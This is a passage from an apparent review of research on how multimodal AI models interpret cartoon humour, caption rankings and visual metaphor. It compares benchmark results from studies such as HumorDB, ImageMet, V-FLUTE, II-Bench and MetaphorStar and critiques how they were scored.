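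The best model, o3, covered 87.5% of the 499 elements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each covered about 80%. All four companies have released newer models since.

The judge agreed with experts on 92% of the 300 decisions that Narad and colleagues checked. It wrongly passed 15% of the bad explanations but wrongly failed only 7% of the good ones, so Narad and colleagues call it lenient and treat the scores as upper limits. That doesn't follow for the best models, because most of the explanations were good, and the judge made about 16 wrong fails and only about 8 wrong passes. At the same error rates, o3's true score would be about 92%, and the judge would inflate scores only for models that cover fewer than about 70% of the elements.

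On a harder subset, made up of the hundred elements that models missed most often, o3 scored 59.9% and GPT-4o 42.7%. These scores are low partly because Narad and colleagues picked elements that the tested models had missed. Still, the misses show what kind of step is difficult for the models. In one cartoon, a distressed elf at a laptop tells two colleagues, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." None of the models explained that Santa, as the boss, had made an improper advance to an employee. In another, a baby leans out of its crib towards a microphone, with the caption "I love his bedtime routine". Only a third of the models identified that "routine" refers to a comedian's routine as well as a child's.

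Other elements in the subset may be too obvious to mention. In one cartoon, a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg while one of two women says, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." The required element is that he should know this because humans don't lay eggs. Only 27% of the models stated it.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was built from. R1-Zero, a version whose reasoning training used only mathematical, scientific and coding problems, came close to R1. These results fit incongruity-resolution theory, since a model that reasons in writing can try one rule after another until the caption makes sense, much as it tries different approaches to a mathematical problem. More reasoning did not always help, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80.4% to 83.6% when allowed a small amount of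 reasoning, then got worse as it was allowed more.

### HumorDB: one funny detail

*HumorDB* (Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, 2024) instead tests models on humour without captions. Its 3,542 images are mostly photographs and edited photographs, along with cartoons, sketches and AI-generated pictures. The dataset excludes any image whose joke depends on writing in it, so a model has to find the clash in the picture alone.

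The set includes 1,271 pairs of nearly identical images. In each pair, Jain and colleagues used editing software or an image-generating model to remove or change the detail that makes the original funny. One cartoon shows surgeons who seem to have cut a mobile phone out of a patient's hand, a joke about people who never put their phones down. The phone is missing from the edited version. Among raters, 83% found the original funny and 86% found the edited version not funny. Across the whole set, raters gave the original the higher rating in 86% of pairs.

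The pairs work like the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset, so a model that labels every surgery cartoon funny will get one of the two versions wrong. Jain and colleagues also touched up both images in each pair so that traces of editing would not reveal which was which. As a further check, they tested the trained models on 650 ordinary, unedited photographs, and the models classified between 62% and 81% of them as not funny.

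Jain and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash without fine-tuning, and fine-tuned other networks on part of the dataset. All the models sorted funny images from unfunny ones better than chance but worse than people, and they scored close to chance on sketches. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about ten points when it was tested only on the original images, which suggests that its training data included some of them from the internet or that it tended to answer "funny".

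GPT-4o called both versions of the surgery cartoon funny. For the original, it wrote that the surgeons seemed to be preparing the patient as food and overlooked the phone. For the edited version, it described a surgeon throwing organs like a basketball. In other pairs, it found the detail that made the original funny. It explained that a snowboarder seemed to be stepping on the moon, and called the version without the moon unfunny.

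Human raters nevertheless gave the explanations good marks for identifying the source of the humour, averaging 3.9 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Gemini. A fluent explanation can evidently satisfy a reader, but the edited twin exposes the cases where the model missed the point. The models date from 2024, and both companies have since released much stronger ones.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to rate how funny each image was from 1 to 10. Individual ratings typically differed from the image's average rating by 2.72 points (root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight), about the same as ratings drawn at random from the dataset (2.69). The best fine-tuned model had an error of only 1.68, since it was trained to predict the average. People agree fairly well on whether an image contains a joke, but one person's rating is a poor predictor of how funny others will find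 it.

### Which caption is funnier?

Early work on the contest studied how funny captions were without testing whether a model understood them. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) compared a dozen automatic ways of picking the funniest caption. The best signs were negative sentiment, references to people, and wording close to that of the other entries, all of which a program can measure from the captions alone.

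Shortcuts of this kind also affect Hessel and colleagues' ranking task. T5-11B, given only the captions, agreed with the editors' choices 64.5% of the time, and the three people who saw the cartoons agreed 64.6% of the time. People matched the public's choices 83.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% for T5-11B and 73.3% for GPT-4 with human notes. Predicting a few editors' choices evidently takes knowledge of their habits that ordinary readers lack.

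Later studies therefore mostly rely on the public's votes. Visitors to the contest's voting page rate captions as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". The voting system adapts as votes come in to find the best captions, so some receive a few dozen ratings and others a few thousand. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) published eight years of this data, with more than 250 million votes on over 2.2 million captions.

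The usual test pairs a caption from the top ten with one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. The lower-ranked caption has still beaten thousands of others and usually contains a joke that works. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo picked the higher-ranked caption about 70% of the time. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training language models for creative association, gives an example in which a vendor has set up on top of a pyramid and a man is handing a hot dog to a woman. One caption jokes that the grill marks could pass for hieroglyphs. The other is "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" A reader can understand both jokes without knowing which caption ranked higher.

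Kazemi and colleagues made the task harder for their benchmark, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They mixed one top-ten caption with nine weaker ones and asked models to pick it out. In one cartoon, a person in a suit of armour sits with someone in a restaurant, and the correct caption is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged." The best model, GPT-4o, scored 23.0%, compared with 10% for random guessing. DeepSeek R1 scored 20.0% and o3-mini 16.0%.

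Most of the drop from 70% with two captions to 23% with ten comes from the format. If a model prefers the good caption to any one weak caption 70% of the time, a standard model of choice gives the good caption a weight of 7 and each weak one a weight of 3. With nine weak captions, the expected score is then 7 ÷ (7 + 9 × 3) = 21%. The ten-caption version leaves more room to measure improvement, but it doesn't reveal a new weakness.

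It shows that reasoning helps less here than in HumorBench. On a task with invented arithmetic, o3-mini scored 73.0% and GPT-4o scored 5.5%, yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the captions. Working through a problem can uncover why a caption makes sense, but not how New Yorker readers voted.

Faulty descriptions also made the task harder. The models read GPT-4o's descriptions of the cartoons, and *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Kuan Lok Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 23.5% of them. (Kuan Lok Zhou is not the Zhou of the meme study.) For example, GPT-4o described a turtle facing a snake in a cartoon that shows two snakes meeting while one is still swallowing a calf-like animal.

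### Learning the audience's taste

Kuan Lok Zhou and colleagues split ranking into three parts: seeing the cartoon, working out the joke, and knowing what this audience likes. They tried to improve GPT-4o at each one.

Correcting the descriptions raised its accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of both captions, written by the early reasoning model o1-preview, raised it to 76%, while GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%. The quality of the explanations was not the main obstacle, since one of the study's humour experts judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's captured the joke.

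For the third part, they first told the model to judge as a particular kind of reader, such as a literature student or a lawyer. The best of the nine personas, a female lawyer, raised GPT-4o's score on 200 pairs by three percentage points, or six answers. Telling it to judge as Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference.

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Kuan Lok Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o to pick the caption the public preferred, using 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, and tested it on 100 other cartoons. It chose correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4o with the best prompts. Without the explanations, the fine-tuned model scored 79.4%, so most of the gain came from the public's preferences.

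Five experts took a similar test on 50 cartoons. They averaged 78%, and their majority vote was right 84% of the time. Mankoff, a co-author of the study, did best with 85.3%. The fine-tuned model did better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one. The comparison is rough because the experts always compared the top caption with the one ranked 1,000th, while the model's pairs came from the whole top ten. The experts also saw the cartoons, while the model worked from descriptions that people had helped correct.

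Pairs of captions closer in rank are harder for both experts and models. When one caption ranked in the thirties and the other just above 300, the experts averaged 61.6% and the fine-tuned model 63.2%. GPT-4o with prompts alone scored 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Training on a few thousand pairs of captions ranked by the public helped far more than better descriptions and explanations did. GPT-4o's low ranking score therefore came largely from not knowing this audience's taste, rather than from failing to get the jokes. Some researchers now use the task mainly to test how well models predict taste. *Anamnesis*, a 2026 paper on simulating survey respondents, uses it to check a method for imitating people's answers.

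### Training a model to resolve incongruities

Vural and colleagues tried to improve comprehension and ranking together by teaching models the steps of incongruity-resolution theory. They trained open Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters in three stages.

In the first stage, the models read background material on cartoon humour, including guides to caption writing and discussions among experienced contestants. This material was meant to teach them what cartoonists treat as odd and how they phrase a punchline.

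In the second stage, the models learned from worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these from human notes on the cartoons, following a template based on expert advice. GPT-4o then rephrased them to read like comments on the picture itself, and people checked the results. In one example, a giant amoeba occupies an airplane seat beside an annoyed man. The reasoning describes the scene, identifies the amoeba as the odd element, and then assesses five captions in turn. "Mind if I cut through?" fails because the man isn't trying to pass. The chosen caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats," which explains the man's annoyance by applying an airline's rule for large passengers to a normally microscopic creature.

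The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Vural and colleagues scored each answer as

R = λₐRₐ + λ_f R_f + [Rₐ = 1] × (λₚRₚ + λₛRₛ)

where Rₐ rewards the right choice of caption, R_f the required format, Rₚ reasoning that refers to what is really in the cartoon, and Rₛ a style that follows captionists' advice. The λ values set how much each part counts. The bracket equals 1 if the chosen caption is right and 0 otherwise, so a model earns nothing for well-observed reasoning that ends in the wrong answer. A small language model judged the last two parts.

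The training helped models of every size. The table compares the largest model's scores with earlier scores on Hessel and colleagues' tasks. The ranking scores are based on the public's preferences.

| System | Input | Matching | Ranking | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Cartoon | 62.3% | 57.0% | Hessel and colleagues |
| GPT-4, five examples | Human notes | 84.5% | 73.3% | Hessel and colleagues |
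| Three people close to the project | Cartoon | 94.0% | 83.7% | Hessel and colleagues |
| o3 | Cartoon | 83.3% | 62.9% | Vural and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Cartoon | 56.0% | 55.6% | Vural and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B after the three stages | Cartoon | 69.3% | 76.1% | Vural and colleagues |
| 21 non-experts | Cartoon | 53.0% | 65.6% | Vural and colleagues |

The results show the same split between comprehension and taste. The trained model was 13 points better than o3 at ranking, or predicting which captions win, but 14 points worse at matching, or finding the caption that fits.

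The gains were smaller on the pairs from Kuan Lok Zhou and colleagues' study. When choosing between a top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000, the largest model improved from 53.7% to 62.6%, still below o3's 69.1%. On the closest pairs, its score barely changed, from 50.3% to 50.9%. The professional who had matched every caption correctly scored only 60% and 40% on these two sets, so even a very good reader of the contest can disagree with its voters.

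Vural and colleagues credit the worked examples as the main source of improvement, but in their own comparisons on the smallest model, most of it seems to have come from reinforcement learning, where the model practises with feedback on its answers. The worked examples alone raised matching from 42.7% to 47.0%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 56.7%, and all three stages together to 59.7%. With the first two stages in place, rewarding only the right answer and format gave 60.7%, so adding rewards for perception and style did not improve matching. Those rewards did raise the ranking score from 58.0% to 64.4%.

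To see whether the skill carried over to other humour, Vural and colleagues tested the smallest model on two datasets without further training. YesBut consists of two-panel drawings whose humour lies in a contradiction between the panels. The model's score for choosing a drawing's underlying message rose from 43.2% to 74.9%, and its score for choosing the title rose from 29.1% to 63.3%. The second dataset was the humorous part of DeepEval, a benchmark about the deeper meaning of images, where the model's score for picking the right meaning rose from 10.3% to 54.4%. That part has only 29 images, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points.

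The YesBut gains are too large to be luck, but they don't prove that the model learned a general way of resolving incongruities. All of these tests, like the training, are multiple choice, and the only comparison is with the untrained model. A model trained in the same way on questions unrelated to humour might also have improved, by learning to weigh each option before answering.

The trained models still make mistakes at each step of the theory. One mistook a Viking warrior for the Grim Reaper because of the shape of his weapon, and so chose the wrong caption. The larger models made fewer such errors. Another model, trained on the worked examples but not yet with rewards, focused on the word "plane" in a caption and missed that the cartoon was about Superman. After training with rewards, it did refer to popular culture, but it described a flying pose that wasn't in the drawing and still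 didn't explain the catchphrase that the joke depends on.

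## Visual metaphor: presenting one thing as another

To get the joke about passing the cow, a reader has to find a rule that connects a coffee mug with a cow. A visual metaphor also connects two things, but it often has no caption, and the reader has to decide which of the two the picture is about. Models often get this wrong even when they recognise both things.

### Target and source

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as a figure of speech, in which people understand one concept by applying what they know about another. In "life is a journey", life is the target, the concept being described, and the journey is the source, the concept used to describe it. The metaphor maps parts of the source onto parts of the target, so the traveller corresponds to a person, a fork in the road to a decision and the destination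 to a goal. Other parts of the source, such as the price of the ticket, usually have no counterpart.

A reader who understands a metaphor knows the target, the source and the quality that the source lends to the target. Swapping the target and source can change the meaning. "This surgeon is a butcher" is an insult, while "this butcher is a surgeon" is a compliment. English word order shows which job the speaker is describing, but a picture has no word order.

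### How pictures make metaphors

Charles Forceville, who studies metaphor in pictures, distinguishes pictorial from multimodal metaphor. In a pictorial metaphor, such as an advertisement showing a car with a cheetah's legs, the image alone conveys both target and source. A multimodal metaphor needs both image and words. The meme with the spilling water is multimodal, since the picture shows the water and only the caption mentions information.

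Artists commonly combine the target and source through juxtaposition or fusion. Juxtaposition places them side by side, such as a car and a cheetah crouching in the same pose. Fusion merges them into one object, such as a car with a cheetah's legs or a politician with an animal's body in an editorial cartoon. They can also put one thing where the other belongs, or suggest the source only through a colour, texture or shape.

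Following Forceville, *Looking Beyond the Pixels* (Kundu, Shekhar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) points out that viewers have to infer the target from composition, emphasis and what they already know. To state the metaphor, they then have to put it into a sentence of the form "A is B", and several sentences may fit the same picture. A car with a cheetah's legs could mean that the car is fast, that it is graceful or that its driver is a menace. Even the finished sentence can be ambiguous. "Life is a box of chocolates" might mean that life is sweet, but in the film *Forrest Gump* it means that life is unpredictable. Anyone who writes the "correct" answer for a test has therefore chosen one interpretation.

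Kundu and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by writing every metaphor as a simile, "A is as B as C", which names the quality as well as the target and source. Their dataset, ImageMet, focuses on pictorial metaphors.

### Jewellery on a plate

One ImageMet picture shows a person and a plate with jewellery on it. The intended meaning is "The food is as costly as jewellery." Food is the target, jewellery is the source and cost is the quality they share. However, the list of objects that a model extracted from the picture includes no food. A viewer has to notice that the jewellery lies where a meal should be.

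Kundu and colleagues use this picture to illustrate a prompting method with four stages:

1. The model looks at the picture and makes a first guess. Here it wrote "A woman is as extravagant as a jeweler", which captures the luxury but takes the woman for the target.
2. The model writes a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the picture and the relations between them. The list has a person, jewellery and a plate, and records that the jewellery is on the plate.
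3. The model answers a series of questions. The first ones are factual, about the objects, their arrangement, what any people are doing and any visible text. The later ones ask for the source, the target and the shared quality. The model answered jewellery, food and cost.
4. The model revises its first guess using the scene graph and its answers, and arrives at the intended simile.

The scene graph helps because it records the relation that the first guess ignored. The third-stage instructions suited this picture less well because they stated that the target is usually visible and the source may not be. Here the source, the jewellery, is visible and the target, the food, is not.

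### Captioning and multiple choice in ImageMet

The test set has 350 images, some of them real advertisements, which Kundu and colleagues found with search terms such as "metaphor" and "symbolism". Two master's students with experience of linguistic annotation each wrote a simile for every image. They then met to agree on one, and discarded the image if they couldn't.

*MetaCLUE* (2022), an earlier test of visual metaphor, covered classifying, locating, captioning, generating and answering questions about such metaphors. Kundu and colleagues did not use its data because it is not public, and they note that its captioning study evaluated only one model.

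In the captioning task, one of ImageMet's two tasks, the model writes a simile for the image. A program converts the model's simile and the students' simile into vectors and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Sentences with similar meanings should score near 100 even if they use different words.

In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the target from three options, the source from three options and the quality from five adjectives. The wrong options for the target and source are the other parts of the same metaphor. For the plate, the model would have to choose between food, jewellery and cost for both the target and the source, so recognising all three is not enough. The wrong adjectives come from a long literal description of the image and are only moderately close to the right one.

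On the captioning task, GPT-4o scored 70.06 when it had four worked examples and went through the four stages. A linguistics expert scored 68.19 on the same images. The multiple-choice results look very different.

| | Target | Source | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on ImageMet | 51% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 56% | 67% |
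| GPT-4o, examples and four stages | 75% | 62% | 74% |
| Linguistics expert | 93% | 92% | 90% |

The same model was slightly ahead of the expert on captions but about 16 to 30 points behind on the parts of the metaphor. The captioning score mostly measures how close a caption is to one agreed wording, and a good reader may well choose another. For an image that combines coffee beans with a syringe, the students' simile was "Caffeine is as addictive as drugs." The expert wrote "Coffee is as energizing as medicine", which turns a warning into praise but is a legitimate reading of the picture. The expert loses marks because the scoring accepts only the meaning of the students' simile.

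The models also gained from learning what the captions should look like. GPT-4o scored 59.49 without examples and 70.00 with four worked examples, and adding the four stages raised this only to 70.06. The stages were designed to improve the analysis of the pictures, so they should have added more if better analysis explained the ten-point gain.

As a check, two other master's students judged the captions for 100 images, including whether each one captured the essence of the metaphor. The expert did best on this question. Of the automatic scores, the vector comparison agreed best with the students, but its correlation with their judgements was only 0.57, which means it accounts for about a third of the variation in them.

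The multiple-choice task is better evidence, since the options fix the wording. The expert, who had lost marks on captions, identified the parts of the students' metaphors more than nine times out of ten. But this was only one expert, and ordinary readers might do worse. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the models' captions draw on familiar comparisons memorised in training. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain how GPT-4o could write a plausible simile and then confuse its source with its target.

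### Three kinds of mistake

Kundu and colleagues describe three recurring errors. One is the domain swap, in which the model recognises both halves of the metaphor but reverses them, for example by taking an image to mean that jewellery is as costly as food when it means that food is as costly as jewellery.

The second error is to take a pictured object literally when it represents an idea. For the coffee picture, Qwen2-VL-7B compared coffee beans to a syringe, although the syringe stands for drugs. After fine-tuning on ImageMet's 2,000 synthetic training examples, the model wrote "drug" instead. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy by 5 points for the target and 8 for the quality, but did not raise it for the source. Idioms present a similar problem, and Wei He's *More Than Meets the Eye* studies it with paired drawings of their literal and idiomatic senses.

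Models fail when a picture only hints at the metaphor's target or source. They pick another conspicuous object instead, or use a stereotyped comparison.

The closed models in the study were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have both released much stronger models since. A newer benchmark, *Seeing the Abstract* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also focuses on metaphors that images convey without words.

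Naming the target and source is harder still when there are no options to choose from. *Towards Multimodal Metaphor Understanding* (2025) introduces a Chinese dataset on which GPT-4's accuracy at this was about 20%. Human evaluators scored its answers about twice as high, probably because many that didn't match the reference were acceptable. Larger datasets of multimodal metaphor have followed, including *M3UCD*, which has 15,345 examples, each with 12 hand-labelled attributes. *MetaGPT*, by Bo Xu, Wang and colleagues, presents a model built specifically for metaphors in memes.

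### Pictures that only hint at their subject

The empty place on the plate also involves metonymy, in which one thing stands for another that people closely associate with it. A plate suggests food because it holds food, just as a syringe suggests drugs. A metaphor links things from different areas of life, such as jewellery and food. A viewer of the jewellery picture has to understand the metonymy before the metaphor.

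Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026) test this step separately in *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*. In their dataset, ViMET, an image suggests a concept without showing it, as a canvas and a brush might suggest an artist. The model chooses the concept from four options. One image shows an elderly man, an hourglass and a child inside the sand. The correct answer is "age", and the other options are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability".

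To make the images, a language model, Llama 3.1, listed objects associated with each concept and described a scene that used some of them without naming the concept. An image generator then drew the scene. Ghosh and colleagues left out concrete concepts such as "table", because a table is hard to suggest without drawing one. People labelled the images, and each of the 1,000 concepts in the final set has a realistic and a more fanciful picture that successfully suggest it.

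People answered 86.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.9% for the best model, InternVL3-78B, and 65.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine models scored between 61% and 66%, and size made little difference. Llama 3.2 scored 61.2% with 11 billion parameters and 62.7% with 90 billion. Some of the errors may come from the wrong options, which Ghosh and colleagues chose to be close in meaning and appearance to the right answer, though people could still tell most of them apart. Google has released newer Gemini models since this test.

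### V-FLUTE: does the picture support the claim?

ImageMet requires models to identify the parts of a metaphor, while *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can tell what follows from it. Each example in the paper's dataset, V-FLUTE, pairs an image with a claim. The model decides whether the image supports the claim (entailment) or contradicts it, and explains why. One illustration shows soldiers with red skin, horns and pitchforks, and the claim is "The soldiers were angels." The right answer is "contradiction", because the soldiers look like demons.

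V-FLUTE has 6,027 examples of metaphor, simile, idiom, sarcasm and humour, which Saakyan and colleagues adapted from older datasets, including MemeCap and the New Yorker cartoons. The figurative meaning is in the image in some examples and in the claim in others, and in the cartoons it depends on both. Language models drafted most of the explanations, and three experts checked and corrected them.

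The experts edited about 65% of the explanations for images that contained a metaphor, but only about 7% of those for photographs paired with a figurative sentence. The two figures aren't a fair comparison of difficulty because an older ChatGPT model wrote the first set of explanations from text descriptions, while GPT-4 wrote the second from the photographs themselves.

Saakyan and colleagues report an ordinary F1 score, which counts only the label, and a stricter one, which also counts an answer as wrong if its explanation differs too much from the reference. With five worked examples, GPT-4 scored 69.4 on labels and 49.8 under the strictest explanation requirement. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, fine-tuned on V-FLUTE and a larger literal dataset, scored 74.9 and 48.8. GPT-4o, released after the dataset was finished, scored 79.4 and 56.3 with five examples. Random guessing would score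 about 50 on labels.

The gap between a model's two scores was wider for metaphors in the image than for metaphors in the claim. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that figurative meaning is harder for models to explain when it is in the image. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in the kind of image and in how heavily people edited the reference explanations, which affects how closely a model's wording can match them.

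The labels are also partly predictable without the images. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaVA model with a white square in place of every image, and it scored 64.8, compared with 72.8 for the same model with the images. The model with the white squares was 15 points above random, so about two thirds of the gain over random came from the claims alone, though the paper emphasises the eight points that the images added.

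The way the dataset was assembled may explain this. In the sarcasm examples, the original human caption always contradicts the image and the GPT-4 rewrite always agrees with it, so a model could learn to tell them apart by GPT-4's style. All 651 New Yorker examples have the label "entailment", so a model can label them correctly just by recognising a cartoon caption.

Two experts with linguistics training averaged 89.1 on 99 test examples, while the fine-tuned LLaVA model scored 77.3 on the same examples. The model scored higher than the experts on sarcasm (85.4 to 68.9), though Saakyan and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up misleading patterns in training. It also scored slightly higher on images containing metaphors (81.3 to 78.8). Both experts interpreted every meme correctly, while the model scored 78.0 on memes.

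### What goes wrong in the explanations

Two experts also judged the explanations for 95 examples. They agreed that about 51% of GPT-4's were adequate, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned LLaVA model and 30% for a larger LLaVA model that wrote a scene graph first. Saakyan and colleagues sort most of the failures into three types:

- **Hallucination** means describing something that isn't in the image. One model wrote that a sharp pencil had a blunt tip, and so rejected the claim that it was as sharp as a knife.
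- **Incomplete reasoning** misses the figurative part. In one image, two characters face each other amid iceberg imagery, and the claim is that they looked at each other "in an almost hostile way". The model mentioned their tense expressions but not the ice, so it chose the right label without explaining the metaphor.
- **Unsound reasoning** draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. A man in a boat holds a large amount of money and a chart with an arrow pointing upwards. The model decided that he was navigating rough waters and that the image supported a claim about a terrible recession.

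GPT-4's most common error was hallucination, while the LLaVA models' was unsound reasoning. The model with the scene graph also gave many incomplete explanations, perhaps because it described only the objects listed in the graph. The four-stage method in ImageMet could have the same problem, so it follows the scene graph with questions about the metaphor's source and target.

Kundu and colleagues provide some evidence that what a model learns about metaphor from ImageMet transfers to V-FLUTE. After training on ImageMet, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on V-FLUTE's metaphors and similes rose from 46.6% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on humour, sarcasm and irony stayed at about 60%. This difference makes it less likely that the training simply made the model better at answering questions of this type.

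### II-Bench and CII-Bench

Many images suggest something that a single simile can't express. *II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the broader "implication" of an image. Its 1,222 images include illustrations, memes, posters, comics, logos and paintings. Annotators marked 955 of them as metaphors, and others use symbolism, contrast or exaggeration.

Fifty students collected the images and wrote 1,434 questions about them, each with six options, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. They started from 20,150 images and removed duplicates, images with too much text and images without a deeper meaning. Because text is limited, the picture usually matters more than the words.

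People averaged 90.3%, and the best person scored 98.2%. Among the 20 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Qwen-VL-MAX scored highest, at 74.8%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 73.9%, the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B at 73.8% and GPT-4o at 72.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 80.9%, narrowing the gap to the average person from about 15 points to about 9.

Liu and colleagues found that models did worse on images about art and psychology than on those about the environment, and they attribute this to difficulty with abstract material. People also found the same subjects harder, scoring 86.6% on psychology and 96.1% on the environment. Qwen-VL-MAX scored about 14 points lower than people on psychology and 20 points lower on the environment, although the environment category has only 51 questions. This suggests that the psychology questions were harder for everyone.

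*Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Chenhao Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CII-Bench, a Chinese counterpart to II-Bench, which Chenhao Zhang also co-authored. CII-Bench has 698 images and 800 questions, again with six options each. The images include traditional Chinese paintings, in which empty space or a solitary figure may carry a conventional meaning.

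The best model scored 64.4%, while people averaged 78.2% and the best person reached 81.0%. Models did markedly worse on traditional culture than on other subjects. People also scored lower here than on II-Bench, so part of the models' drop between the two benchmarks comes from harder or more ambiguous questions. The best model trailed the average person by about 14 points, close to the original gap on II-Bench.

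The options can be very similar. For a painting of a person alone in a snowy landscape, they include serenity, loneliness, sadness and longing for family. A comic shows someone trying to put out a candle with a feather. The options treat this as satire of people who try things blindly, praise for perseverance or praise for innovation, among other interpretations, so recognising the feather and the candle is not enough to answer the question.

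Both research groups found that most models improved when the prompt told them whether an image was positive, neutral or negative. They take this as a sign that models have trouble recognising emotion. But the label also helps models eliminate wrong answers. A model told that the candle comic is negative can eliminate the options that praise someone, and one told that the snowy painting is positive can eliminate loneliness and sadness. The improvement therefore overstates how much the models misjudge emotion.

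### MetaphorStar: learning from true and false statements

Chenhao Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) turned II-Bench into training material in *MetaphorStar*. They gave GPT-4.1 the written description and intended meaning of each image and had it write five to about ten statements about the image, some true and some false. For the plate of jewellery, one statement might be that the plate holds a meal and another that the picture is about the price of food. True-or-false questions are easy to grade automatically, and a series of them covers both what the picture shows and what it means.

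They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on these statements by reinforcement learning, as Vural and colleagues did for cartoon captions. The model first describes the image, then analyses its meaning and then answers "true" or "false". It produces five answers to the same question. Half of each answer's reward is for being correct and half for following the required layout. The training then compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with the other four:

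Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the five rewards

If all five answers follow the layout and two are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. When all five are correct, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the useful questions are the ones it sometimes gets wrong.

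The main models trained on only 984 statements about 100 images. Zhang, Niu and Li tested them on true-or-false statements about 50 other images, on multiple-choice questions and on questions that need a written answer. A model grades the written answers.

| Model | True or false | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| The same, after training | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
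| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56% | 62% | 3.08 |
| The same, after training | 74% | 78% | 3.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 74% | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52% | 60% | 3.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |

Gemini's 58% on the true-or-false test, which Zhang, Niu and Li consider a sign of a severe deficiency, looks worse than it is because of how the test appears to be scored. An image apparently counts as correct only if the model judges all of its roughly ten statements correctly. If statements were scored separately, random guessing would give about 50%, yet several models scored 20% or less. All the scores are also multiples of 2%, which fits 50 images but not 492 separate statements. If errors were independent and all statements equally hard, a model would need to be right about 95% of the time on each statement to get 58% of images right. The trained 32-billion-parameter model would need about 97%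 for its score.

Each multiple-choice question is also worth 2 percentage points, so the trained model's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on that test may be a single question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, matched the trained model's 78%. The improvement over the untrained Qwen models is much larger and holds on all three tests, including two formats that the training didn't use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since this comparison.

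The training and test sets may also share images, although Zhang, Niu and Li describe them as strictly separate. They count 1,434 images in II-Bench, but the benchmark has 1,222 images and 1,434 questions. If they treated each question as a separate image, the same picture could be in both sets. This would matter most for the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on all the remaining data, which scored 84% on the true-or-false test.

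Training on worked examples of reasoning unexpectedly lowered the smaller Qwen model's multiple-choice score from 46% to 28%, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not raise it again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written a chain of reasoning for each of the 984 statements, which the Qwen model learned to imitate. Zhang, Niu and Li attribute the drop to a loss of variety. After imitation, the model strongly favoured one continuation at each step, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to choose from.

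Vural and colleagues got their best matching scores on cartoons by combining worked examples with reinforcement learning. One possible reason MetaphorStar got a different result is that its examples contained only true-or-false questions, while Vural and colleagues' examples used the same multiple-choice format as their test. In MetaphorStar, training on worked examples did raise the score for written answers, from 2.34 to 3.34. Zhang, Niu and Li found that the model grading these answers treated long ones with contradictory interpretations as thorough, and they attribute the increase to this.

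They also argue that learning about metaphor improves visual reasoning in general. The 32-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.9 points on ten reasoning benchmarks unrelated to metaphor. More than half of this gain came from MMMU, a test of university subjects, on which the untrained model had scored 33.6%, below the two smaller untrained versions. The average gain on the other nine was about 1.4 points.

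## Satire that works by contradiction

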